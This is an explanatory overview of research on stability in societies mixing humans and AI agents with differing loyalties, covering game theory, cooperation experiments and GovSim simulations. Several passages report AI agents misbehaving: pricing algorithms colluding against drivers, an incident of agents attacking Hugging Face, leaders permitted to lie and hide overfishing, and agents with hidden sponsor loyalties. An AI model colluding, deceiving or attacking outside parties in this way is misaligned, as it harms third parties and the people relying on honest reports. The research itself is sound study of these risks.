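# The stability of societies that mix humans with AI agents of differing loyalties

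## What are an AI agent's loyalties, and when is a society stable?

AI agents are computer programs that carry out tasks for someone with little step-by-step supervision. Most are now built on large language models, and they write messages, compare prices, place orders and run other software. An agent's principal is the person, group or organisation it acts for. Agents of different principals increasingly interact with one another and with people who have no agent. Together they form a hybrid population, in which humans and AI agents affect one another's payoffs. Whether such a population reaches lasting cooperation or falls into conflict depends largely on whose interests the agents serve.

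Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a small example of a society whose members have differing loyalties. Its agents belong to many different users, and they post, comment and vote. Anyone can read the posts, but it is much harder to tell on whose behalf an agent wrote them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell from the public record how much of a post comes from the agent's own decisions and how much from a user's prompt, and cannot see the incentives behind it. For example, two agents may argue because their users disagree, or because one user asked for an argument.

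An AI agent is loyal to those whose interests its behaviour serves, whatever it says and whoever owns it. The most familiar loyalty is to the user, as when an assistant negotiates the rent for a tenant. Other agents serve the developer that built them or the operator that deploys them. A shop's AI assistant, for example, can be pleasant to customers while trying to increase the shop's profit margin. Agents can also serve a state or faction. Palantir, an American software company, has already developed language-model tools for military planning (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*). Finally, an agent can be loyal to humans in general, including people who have never heard of it, or to its own goals, such as acquiring resources or spreading copies of itself.

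*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) compares altruistic and selfish agents in a model economy. AI farmers grow hops or barley, trade with each other to brew beer, and divide the beer between giving it to humans and expanding their own farms. An "altruist" farmer gives humans a good part of its beer, while a "selfish" one invests all of it in new farms.

Real agents mix these loyalties. In a single conversation, an assistant may follow its developer's rules, a company's instructions and a user's request, and a sponsor may also have given it a hidden loyalty. The five kinds of loyalty don't sort agents into good and bad. An agent is aligned if its behaviour benefits humans, whether it serves one person or everybody. A malicious agent works to harm others or break the society's rules, and may be doing what its principal wants.

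*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two coordination problems. "Vertical" coordination is between an agent and its principal, and it succeeds when the agent does what the principal intends. "Horizontal" coordination is between principals whose interests differ. Most work on making AI safe has addressed the vertical problem, and solving it leaves the horizontal one unsolved.

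### Training an agent to be loyal

Researchers now have training methods specifically for the vertical problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, define loyalty more narrowly than above, as control over information. A loyal agent does not reveal facts that the other side could use against its principal, or let planted information sway its decisions. In their tests, GPT-5.5, a leading commercial model, disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental.

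The benchmark holds 10,298 scenarios, from salary negotiations to insurance claims and fund recommendations. In the leakage half, the agent replies to a counterparty, and a second language model, which has never seen the principal's private file, tries to reconstruct the secrets from the reply. A judge model scores how recoverable each secret is, from 0 to 1. The reward is *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* is progress on the task and *L* is the average of these scores, weighted by severity. Suppose a tenant has three secrets: a maximum rent (weight 3), a deadline (weight 2) and no other offers (weight 1). A reply that completes the task (*U* = 1) but gives away only the maximum rent has *L* = 3/6 and a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The model writes several candidate replies to each prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce the ones that score above their group's average.

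In the manipulation half, the agent reads genuine and planted evidence shuffled together, then chooses one of three options. It earns the most when it picks the option that the genuine evidence alone supports and bases its reasons on that evidence.

Training cut the leakage score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 37% to under 6%. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% and GPT-5.5 scored 19%. Llama's decisions under manipulation improved less, from 59% to 71% correct, compared with 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. General skill did not make a model more loyal, since one that Huang and colleagues trained only on school mathematics got better at mathematics but worse at both halves of the test. The agents also showed little sign of having simply learned to lie. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training.

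In their ethics statement, Huang and colleagues rank mandatory disclosure, safety and the welfare of third parties above the principal's interests. But the reward has no term for third parties, and the benchmark leaves out cases where the law requires disclosure, so the scores don't measure whether a trained agent would set aside its principal's interests when it should.

Even when both parties are honest, this loyalty can prevent a deal that would benefit them both. Suppose a tenant would pay up to 1,000 a month and a landlord would accept as little as 900. Each has an agent that keeps its principal's limit private. The tenant's agent won't offer more than 880 and the landlord's won't accept less than 1,020, so the deal falls through. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to private information and the incentive to keep it private, and they do not expect more capable AI to remove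 them by default.

### How loyal agents do harm together

Aligning every agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals want different things, as in the failed rental. Hammond and colleagues name three ways a group of agents can fail.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early model, on driving rules from different countries. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to the left. Before fine-tuning, pairs of models failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, even though each drove well by its own country's rules. Miscoordination is probably the easiest of the three failures to fix, since agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead each other and can often coordinate by talking.

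They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome in which parties with partly opposed interests miss a change that would benefit them all, such as a war or an overfished lake. One of their everyday examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can book a table and the restaurants sit half empty. The GovSim benchmark tested a similar problem by asking groups of language-model agents to share fisheries, pastures and a limited capacity for pollution. The best of 15 models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. These were 2024 models, and current ones may well do better. But greater ability won't necessarily help, because the problem lies in the incentives, and a more capable agent can pursue a selfish incentive more effectively.

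Collusion is cooperation that outsiders don't want. From 2017, petrol stations in Germany widely adopted algorithms that adjusted prices to the market and to competitors. Where two stations competed and both could adapt, cooperation at drivers' expense became profitable, and margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% after adoption. This pattern in prices supports collusion but doesn't show it directly. An algorithm designed to seek profit for its owner can start colluding without anyone telling it to.

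### Three games

Three small games capture most of the incentives behind these failures. In each table, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the other player. The payoffs come from Dafoe and colleagues, who call the snowdrift game Chicken and describe it as two drivers on a collision course.

In a social dilemma, such as the one the restaurant assistants face, each party gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

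| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 0.5 more. Both therefore defect and get nothing.

In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
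|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Neither hunter is tempted to cheat a partner who cooperates. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2, so one who distrusts the other will settle for hare.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each prefers to sit in the car while the other shovels, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

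| Snowdrift | Other shovels | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Wait** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. The stag hunt has one in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random, and this will matter below as a tipping point. The snowdrift game has equilibria in which one driver shovels and the other waits, and each driver would rather be the one who waits.

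The games also call for different remedies. In the stag hunt, talk can be enough, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by keeping the promise. In the snowdrift game, a binding commitment works better than talk, because each side can announce that it will wait and then pretend not to hear the other. The prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs or links today's choice to tomorrow's. Repeated play can provide that link if the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. With the payoffs above, steady cooperation with such a partner is the better choice when the chance of meeting again exceeds one in three. Agents that meet only once and under throwaway names don't have this incentive to cooperate.

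### From two players to a population

Nash equilibrium describes players who have already settled on their strategies, but it does not explain how a large population gets there or which equilibrium it reaches. Evolutionary game theory addresses both questions by modeling a population of types, each with a fixed way of behaving, in which successful types spread. Types of AI agent could spread when agents are copied, when users switch to a better product, or when agents imitate one another.

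Replicator dynamics is the simplest rule for how the mix of types in a population changes. A type's share of the population changes at a rate equal to its share multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average payoff, so types with above-average payoffs grow and those with below-average payoffs shrink. (Chassang also divides by the average payoff, which in his model changes the speed but not the direction.)

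In the stag hunt with random meetings and a share *p* of stag hunters, a stag hunter earns *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2.2*p* − 1.2, and a hare hunter earns 0. The two break even at *p* = 6/11, or about 54.5%. If stag hunters start at 60%, they earn 0.12, more than hare hunters, and their share grows until everyone hunts stag. If they start at 50%, they earn −0.10 and die out. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population moves to that state. Here the basin of stag is everything above 54.5%, and the basin of hare is everything below it.

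A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former state after a small invasion by another type. In the stag hunt, a population of all stag hunters and a population of all hare hunters are both stable. When 5% of a stag-hunting population switches to hare, the stag hunters earn 0.89 and the hare hunters earn 0. When 5% of a hare-hunting population switches to stag, the stag hunters earn −1.09. In the prisoner's dilemma, only universal defection is stable. In the snowdrift game, the population settles with half its members shovelling.

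Evolutionary stability therefore doesn't settle whether a population will hunt stag or hare, but stochastic stability does. A state is stochastically stable if a finite population spends a lasting share of its time there when mutations, meaning random changes of type, are rare but never stop. In a population of 100, about 46 stag hunters must switch at around the same time to tip everyone into hare, while about 55 hare hunters must switch to tip everyone back. When mutations are very rare, 46 switches together are far likelier than 55, so over a long enough time the population is nearly always hunting hare, the worse of the two outcomes. Waiting for 46 rare mutations to coincide might take a very long time. Chassang nonetheless suggests that stochastic stability may be the better guide to the medium run in populations of AI agents, where several mutations can build on each other and tip the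 whole group.

### Four things "stable" can mean

Claims about whether a society of humans and AI agents is stable often mix different tests of stability. The weakest test is Nash equilibrium, which requires only that nobody gains by deviating alone, and a society in which everyone defects can meet it.

A stronger test is whether a society returns to its old balance of types after a shock. The shock could be a network outage or a wave of bankruptcies that shifts the balance among the types already present. Recovery depends on the size of the shock. A society of stag hunters recovers if 40% of its members switch to hare hunting, but not if 50% do.

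Resistance to invasion by new types is a separate test, and the result depends on which new types can appear. Suppose all of Chassang's farmers share beer with humans and refuse to trade with anyone who does not. A selfish farmer gains nothing by joining, since nobody will trade with it. A farmer that shares but trades with everyone does exactly as well as the rest. No one gains by deviating, so the population passes the first test. But it fails the invasion test, because nothing drives out the farmers that trade with everyone, and if they become common, selfish farmers find partners and begin to spread.

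The last test is whether humans still fare well, which passing the other three does not guarantee. In the same model, a population made up entirely of selfish farmers is evolutionarily stable but sends humans no beer. Chassang therefore defines a separate standard, evolutionarily stable alignment, which requires that the population be stable and that humans receive a positive amount of output. This is still a weak requirement, since one glass of beer a year would meet it.

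### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof holds for every case that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that the real world meets them. For example, Chassang proves that a population of norm enforcers achieves evolutionarily stable alignment. Norm enforcers keep a rule and refuse to deal with agents that do not keep or enforce it. The proof assumes that farmers can see each other's type before they trade, and that invaders arrive once and in small numbers.

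He then ran the farming game with a language model, gpt-6-luna, making the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds and rewriting the farms' written principles as it went. Over the whole run, farms that began as norm enforcers sent humans about 27% of their beer, compared with about 14% for farms that began as simple altruists. But by the last 20 rounds, the average had fallen to roughly 6% across these two groups and a third, whose farms began by sharing and refusing trade only with partners who did not commit to share. This does not refute the theorem, because rewriting the principles in every round is a harsher test than a single small invasion.

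Chassang warns that the results of such simulations depend on the wording of prompts and the choice of model. The simulations also tend to simplify the agents' loyalties. Lee and colleagues reviewed existing work and found that large social simulations, including one with 10,000 agents, mostly gave the agents cooperative goals. Market simulations gave agents rival goals but often had only two agents. The literature they reviewed still lacks a simulation of a large population with truly divided loyalties.

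Experiments with people can show how humans react, which no simulation can. When researchers randomly assign an artificial member to some groups and not to others, they can attribute the difference in behaviour to that member. Early studies that Dafoe and colleagues cite suggest that the difference can be substantial. But sessions are too short for one type of agent to drive out another, and the stakes are usually small, with no risk of bankruptcy.

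Field data such as the German petrol prices come from real markets but leave some doubt about causes. Incidents are also real events, but they have a more serious weakness. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026 proves that agents can attack an outside party. It can't be used to estimate how often they do, because nobody knows how many comparable groups of agents attacked no one. An incident can also help correct a theory. In Chassang's model, agents with more resources make more copies of themselves, but he interprets the accounts of the attack as showing that ideas spread from agent to agent without the agents multiplying.

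## Do AI agents make people cooperate more or less?

AI agents can make people more or less cooperative, depending on the game and on how people learn. Theorists study this by adding agents with fixed behaviour to an evolutionary game and working out which strategies the humans settle on. Experimenters pair people with machines and count how often the people cooperate. The models' results are mostly encouraging, but in many experiments people take advantage of a cooperative machine.

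### Fixed agents among people who copy what pays

*Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard model. Humans and AI agents meet at random and play a single round of a game. Each AI agent cooperates with a fixed probability and never learns. The humans follow replicator dynamics, so the choice with the higher payoff spreads among them.

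In one version of the snowdrift game, two drivers each earn 1 if both shovel and 0 if both wait. A driver who shovels alone earns 0.3, and one who waits while the other shovels earns 1.2. If a share *q* of the whole population shovels, shovelling earns *q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average and waiting earns 1.2*q*. These averages are equal at *q* = 0.6. Shovelling earns more below 60% and so spreads, while waiting earns more and spreads above 60%, so a population of humans alone settles at 60%.

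In this model, humans cooperate more when the AI agents always wait than when the agents always shovel. If agents take 20 of every 100 places, the total number of shovelers still has to reach 60. Agents that always shovel supply 20 of those, so only 40 of the 80 humans shovel, or 50%. If the agents always wait, the humans have to supply all 60, which is 75% of them.

In the stag hunt above, 60% becomes a tipping point instead of a stable level if a lone stag hunter loses 1.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. With 20 agents that always hunt stag, 40 of the 80 humans are enough to tip the group, so the share of humans needed falls from 60% to 50%. With 20 agents that always hunt hare, that share rises to 75%.

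In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma everyone still ends up defecting, and the agents only change how quickly that happens.

| | No AI agents | 20% always cooperate | 20% always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Snowdrift:** share of humans who end up cooperating | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| **Stag hunt:** share of humans needed to tip the group into cooperation | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** share of humans who end up cooperating | 0% | 0% | 0% |

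These figures match the general formula that Guo and colleagues derive for the snowdrift game and the stag hunt:

*r*\* = *r* + *y*(*r* − *φ*)

Here *r* is the balance point without agents, *y* is the number of agents per human, *φ* is the probability that an agent cooperates, and *r*\* is the new balance point among the humans. With 20 agents to 80 humans, *y* is 0.25. If *r* is 0.6, then *r*\* is 0.6 + 0.25(0.6 − 1) = 0.5 when the agents always cooperate and 0.6 + 0.25(0.6 − 0) = 0.75 when they always defect.

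Their theorems also cover larger numbers of agents. In this snowdrift game, every human shovels once agents that always wait make up 40% of the population, and every human waits once agents that always shovel make up 60%. In the stag hunt, all humans end up hunting stag from any starting point if stag-hunting agents make up 60% of the population, while all end up hunting hare if hare-hunting agents make up 40%.

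More human cooperation isn't necessarily good for humans. In all three snowdrift cases in the table, the average human earns 0.72, because the total amount of shovelling is the same. If half the population is agents that always wait, every human shovels, because the agents leave the work to them, and earns only 0.65. If 70% is agents that always shovel, every human waits and earns 0.84.

### When people copy loosely

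The snowdrift result depends on people following payoffs closely. Guo and colleagues also tried a rule in which a person looks at one other player, human or agent, and copies that player's choice with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Kd*)), where *d* is how much more the other player earns and *K* is the strength of imitation. A defector who looks at a cooperator earning 0.5 less switches to cooperation 38% of the time at *K* = 1 and almost never at *K* = 100.

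The results were much the same as before when imitation was strong, but with weak imitation, cooperative agents raised human cooperation in all three games, even the prisoner's dilemma, because people sometimes copied them although doing so left them worse off.

Whom people meet also matters. When Guo and colleagues placed everyone in a network and let them play only with their neighbours, agents raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and lowered it in the snowdrift game. Ten agents in a network of about 10,000 could have a large effect if they held the best-connected positions, but made almost no difference in random ones.

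### Helping everyone, or only those who help

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda et al., 2023) compares "Samaritan" agents, which always cooperate, even with defectors, to "discriminatory" agents, which help only people who cooperate. The humans in the model play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and use the same copying rule as above. In the simplest version, a cooperator gives up *c* so that the partner gains *b*.

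Samaritans act as role models, because a defector looking for someone to copy is more likely to see a cooperator when they are present. But they give humans no incentive to cooperate, since defectors receive their help too and still save *c*. Discriminatory agents do provide an incentive, because cooperators receive *b* from them and defectors receive nothing. However, they are useless as role models, since each one does whatever the human it is facing does.

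For a very large, well-mixed population, the equations of Booker and colleagues give two thresholds. Samaritans bring everyone to cooperate if their share of the population exceeds 1 − *e*^(−*Kc*), where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *K* is how fast people learn. If *c* is 1, that threshold is about 10% when *K* is 0.1, 63% when *K* is 1 and 99% when *K* is 5. Discriminatory agents need a share above *c*/*b*, where *b* is the benefit of cooperation, however fast people learn. If the benefit is five times the cost, their threshold is 20%.

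So Samaritans do better in what Booker and colleagues call slow-moving societies, where people pay little attention to payoffs when they copy others, while discriminatory agents do better in fast-moving ones. This is hard to apply because the answer depends heavily on *K*, and nobody knows its value for a real society. The comparison also favours discriminatory agents because it assumes they recognise each person's intentions perfectly, which Booker and colleagues list as a limitation.

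### Can there be too many helpful agents?

In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) looked for the best number of agents in a network. They placed the agents at random among people who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy neighbours who earn more. In the basic model, people don't copy the agents.

Some agents behaved much like tit-for-tat, rewarding neighbours that cooperated and giving nothing to those that defected. Others were neutral and gave nothing to any neighbour. In the main example, each member of the network has four neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation is 3.5 times its cost. Without agents, that ratio is slightly too low to favour cooperation, and the formula of Fu and colleagues puts the long-run share of cooperators at about 42%. That share passes 50% once tit-for-tat-like agents make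 up more than 5% of the network, or neutral agents more than 17%.

Cooperation peaked when agents made up between 40% and 50% of the network. At the peak, the formula gives roughly 78% cooperators with the tit-for-tat-like agents and 56% with the neutral ones. With more agents than that, cooperation falls back towards 50%.

A neutral agent does nothing, but it can still help cooperation by filling a place next to a cooperator that a defector might have taken. It also leaves people with fewer human neighbours, and cooperation survives more easily in small neighbourhoods. But when agents are everywhere, cooperators can no longer form clusters, and defectors have few cooperating neighbours to learn from.

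The 40–50% range is not a target for real societies, because the mathematics assumes that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy, and the best share changes with the game and the type of agent. Fu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, some with language-model agents, but not with human subjects. The more useful finding is probably that adding helpful agents can become counterproductive. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with a different cause in the snowdrift game, where a large majority of cooperative agents leaves people with no reason to cooperate.

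### Agents that reciprocate, refuse or hold back

In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common pot, which grows by some factor before everyone shares it equally. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024) compares three policies for AI agents that replace some of the players. Regulators could prescribe the agents' behaviour, leave it to companies and users, or require the agents to mimic the human players. Only the mimicry requirement increased cooperation among the simulated humans.

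Mimicry can work for the same reason that tit-for-tat does. Suppose five players can each pay a dollar into a pot, which is then multiplied by 3 and split equally among them. A player who pays in a dollar gets back only 60 cents of it. An agent that always pays in doesn't change this, because the player receives a share of the agent's money either way. But if one of the other four is an agent that copies the player, paying in brings two dollars into the pot and returns $1.20 to the player, so it is worth doing.

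Refusing a bad deal can also be more effective than offering a good one. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects it. In the paper's model, proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth. Each role has 100 humans, who copy successful players in the same role.

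Generous AI proposers, which always offer half, gave human receivers no reason to insist on a fair share, because strict and lenient receivers earn the same from a fair offer. Strict AI receivers, which reject anything less than half, made stingy offers less profitable. When imitation was weak, one strict AI receiver was enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair. When imitation was very strong, generous AI proposers had no effect, and Song and colleagues calculated that fairness required at least 58 strict AI receivers.

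That last number may be too low. With 58 strict agents and 100 lenient humans, a stingy proposer still earns 0.9 × 100/158, or about 0.57 on average, compared with 0.50 for a fair one. Stingy offers earn less than fair ones only when there are more than 80 strict agents. People who copy almost only what earns more would have little reason to become fair below that number.

Song and colleagues also designed a discriminatory proposer, which offers half only to receivers who would reject anything less. This design needed fewer agents than either unconditional type. But like the discriminatory agents of Booker and colleagues, it requires advance information about how each human will act.

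In the collective-risk dilemma, agents can shift the cost of cooperation onto people. Members of a group pay into a common fund, and if it misses its target, they may all lose whatever they kept. Terrucha, Domingos and colleagues (2025) used this game to study people who delegate their decisions to artificial agents. Suppose that four humans and two agents must raise 120. If each agent pays 30, the humans need only pay 15 each. If the agents pay nothing, the humans must pay 30 each. The group can reach its target in both cases, but in the second, the people the agents act for save money at everyone else's expense.

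### How people treat cooperative machines

The models assume that people respond to an agent as they would to a person who made the same choices. Some evidence suggests that simple agents can help real people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small share of bots behaving at random improved human coordination on a network, and another in which players who always cooperated stabilised cooperation among more selfish people.

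But people often cooperate less with a machine than with a human, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. Distrust doesn't seem to be the main reason. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy 2021) reported nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with a human or an AI partner. Participants trusted the AI partners to cooperate, but took advantage of this by cooperating less with them than with humans.

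*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested in a laboratory how people cooperate with an artificial agent that acts on behalf of a human. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated as often with the agent as with a human, but when the game was repeated a fixed number of times, they cooperated less with the agent. The experimenters also asked people what they expected their partner to do, so that they could distinguish exploitation from self-protection. People were more likely to defect on an artificial partner that they expected to cooperate.

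This appears to conflict with an online experiment on 1,198 people. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* reports that people were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew a human would receive its winnings. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give the other, telling people that a human would receive the money almost doubled their willingness to share, compared with telling them nothing about where it went.

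The two findings are compatible because the experiments make different comparisons. The online experiment compares machines that earn money for a person with machines that don't, while Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compare a machine that acts for a person with the person. Together, they suggest that people are kinder to a machine when a person benefits, but not always as kind as they would be to that person directly. In a hybrid population, then, how people treat an agent depends partly on whom they believe it serves. A tenant's agent may be treated worse than the tenant would be, especially if the other side doesn't know that the tenant exists.

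Incentives can stop people from cooperating less with machines than with humans. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, by Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, describes a repeated public goods game with nearly 2,000 participants. Players cooperated more with partners they took to be machines when they could either reward or punish each other, but still less than with partners they took to be human. This difference disappeared when players could do both.

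### Talking to a language model

Conversation may be an even simpler remedy. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. Most played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. One group couldn't chat with it, another could chat once before each match, and a third could chat before every round. A fourth group played against other people and could also chat before every round.

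| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each match | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Human, chat before every round | about 77% |

People cooperated nearly as much after a single conversation as they did with repeated conversations. With chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another human. That difference was marginally significant overall and not distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven matches. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against a machine penalty when people can talk, but weak evidence that people prefer machines. It can't show whether there was a penalty without chat, because no human pairs played without it.

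The payoffs help to explain why talking was so effective. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. A cautious cooperator cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. On average, two cautious cooperators earn 150 points each over a match. A constant defector earns 105 against a cautious cooperator, who earns 68, and two constant defectors earn 85 each.

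Over a whole match, then, the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt. Cautious cooperation is the better choice if more than about 27% of partners play the same way. As in the simple stag hunt, talking can be enough to get both players to cooperate.

GPT-5.2 was also a reliable partner. It opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten matches. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first, and the AI then punished for longer than humans did. Its play resembled tit-for-tat, so these participants could not exploit it without being punished. People in the experiments on exploitation may have had less to fear from defecting, particularly near the end of a game with a known last round.

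People used different strategies with AI and human partners even when they could chat equally often. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human, at 40%, but nobody appeared to use it with the AI. These estimates are rough, because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player make the same moves when both sides nearly always cooperate. If they are right, unconditional cooperation with AI also carries a risk, because people who stop checking whether their partner cooperates would be easy targets for an agent with other loyalties.

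### What fixed, openly cooperative agents leave out

The models' main omission is the principal, the person or organization an agent serves. An agent that always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma loses money to every defector it meets, and its principal bears the loss. A user who wants the best price has little reason to choose such an agent. A government or charity might pay for such agents as a public service, but most commercial agents will probably serve someone who expects a return. Because the models hold the number of agents constant, they don't show which agents users would keep, which becomes important once the agents themselves compete and evolve.

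It is also uncertain how people will respond to agents. Samaritan agents encourage cooperation mainly by example, and people who feel free to exploit machines may not copy them. Booker and colleagues allow for this by giving people a separate imitation strength for AI role models. Discriminatory agents rely less on being copied because they make cooperation more rewarding, so the experiments on exploitation strengthen the case for them. But they need to judge people correctly, because one that mistakes a cooperator for a defector punishes the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

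Han and colleagues identify another gap, which is that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although a company or interest group may coordinate many of them. In the stag hunt above, suppose that everyone hunts stag and that agents make up 45% of the population. If one company controls all the agents and switches them to hare, only 55% of the population still hunts stag. That is below the tipping point of 60%, so the humans soon give up stag hunting too. If the company controlled only 20% of the population, the same switch would leave 80% hunting stag, and cooperation would survive. A committed minority can also change a group's conventions in other ways, but here the danger comes from agents that cooperated reliably until their owner switched them.

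## What happens when AI agents run a shared society?

Most of the research above is about how AI agents change what people do. Other experiments test whether a group made up only of language-model agents will look after something they share. Some of these societies have lasted as long as the experiment, and others have died out within days. The outcome depends heavily on the choice of model, the wording of the prompts and the way the agents vote.

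### Five fishers and a lake

Much of this work builds on GovSim, the benchmark of fisheries, pastures and pollution mentioned earlier. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave its three games the same arithmetic. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then the catches become public and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

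In the pasture game, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution game, factory owners share a river. Each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean water doubles at the end of the month.

The group can indefinitely take 50 tons a month from a full lake, which is 10 tons per agent. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons instead.

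| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

In the third month there isn't enough for every agent to take 12 tons, so they take 8 each, which empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 32 tons, but would have had 120 over a year by taking 10 a month.

A game lasts until the resource collapses, up to a maximum of 12 months. The smaller models usually exhausted the resource in the first month. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate (the share of runs that last all 12 months), and its average survival time was 9.3 months. Its agents harvested 66 units each out of a possible 120.

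Part of the problem was poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest on their own, the models picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Without discussion, overuse rose by about 22%. Survival time increased by four months on average when each agent's memory included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues see this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the warning also told the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly by sparing them the calculation.

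Newer models seem to manage the basic task better. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a version of the fishery. In 72.5% of runs with a full-sized lake and no special institutions, the fish lasted all 12 rounds and at least one agent was still fishing. Most of the 2024 models never managed a full year. The two tests differ because Rehm used only the fishery, the easiest of the original three games, and made each agent catch enough to live on.

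### Electing a leader

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added an election to each round of GovSim. Several candidates each write a policy for managing the resource, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. Agents don't have to follow the policy, because each still chooses its catch in private. After the harvest, only the leader sees the true figures, and it writes a report for the group. In some runs the prompt allows agents to lie in public, so a leader can hide its own overfishing. The fish stock is also less predictable than in the original game, because the fish left after each harvest multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. A catch that was safe last month may therefore be too large this month.

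Some candidates aimed to maximise the group's reward, even at their own expense, while others wanted as much as possible for themselves and as little as possible for everyone else. Voters most often elected candidates who put the group first. Across a range of high-performing models, elected leadership raised the group's total harvest by 55% and its survival time by 129%.

This is encouraging for a society of mixed loyalties, since the voters could have chosen selfish leaders and mostly didn't. However, they judged the candidates largely by what they wrote. An agent secretly working for someone else could also write a public-spirited policy, so voters would find it harder to reject than a candidate whose prompt makes it openly selfish.

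Groups may not always do best under generous leaders. Faulkner and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which agents had to contribute to keep a colony running. Less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they were more willing to pressure others into contributing.

### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm's agents go further and write laws that bind everyone. Each law is a short computer program that can cap catches, fine agents that take too much, move savings from one agent to another, or expel a member. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the society and shows voters the results. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

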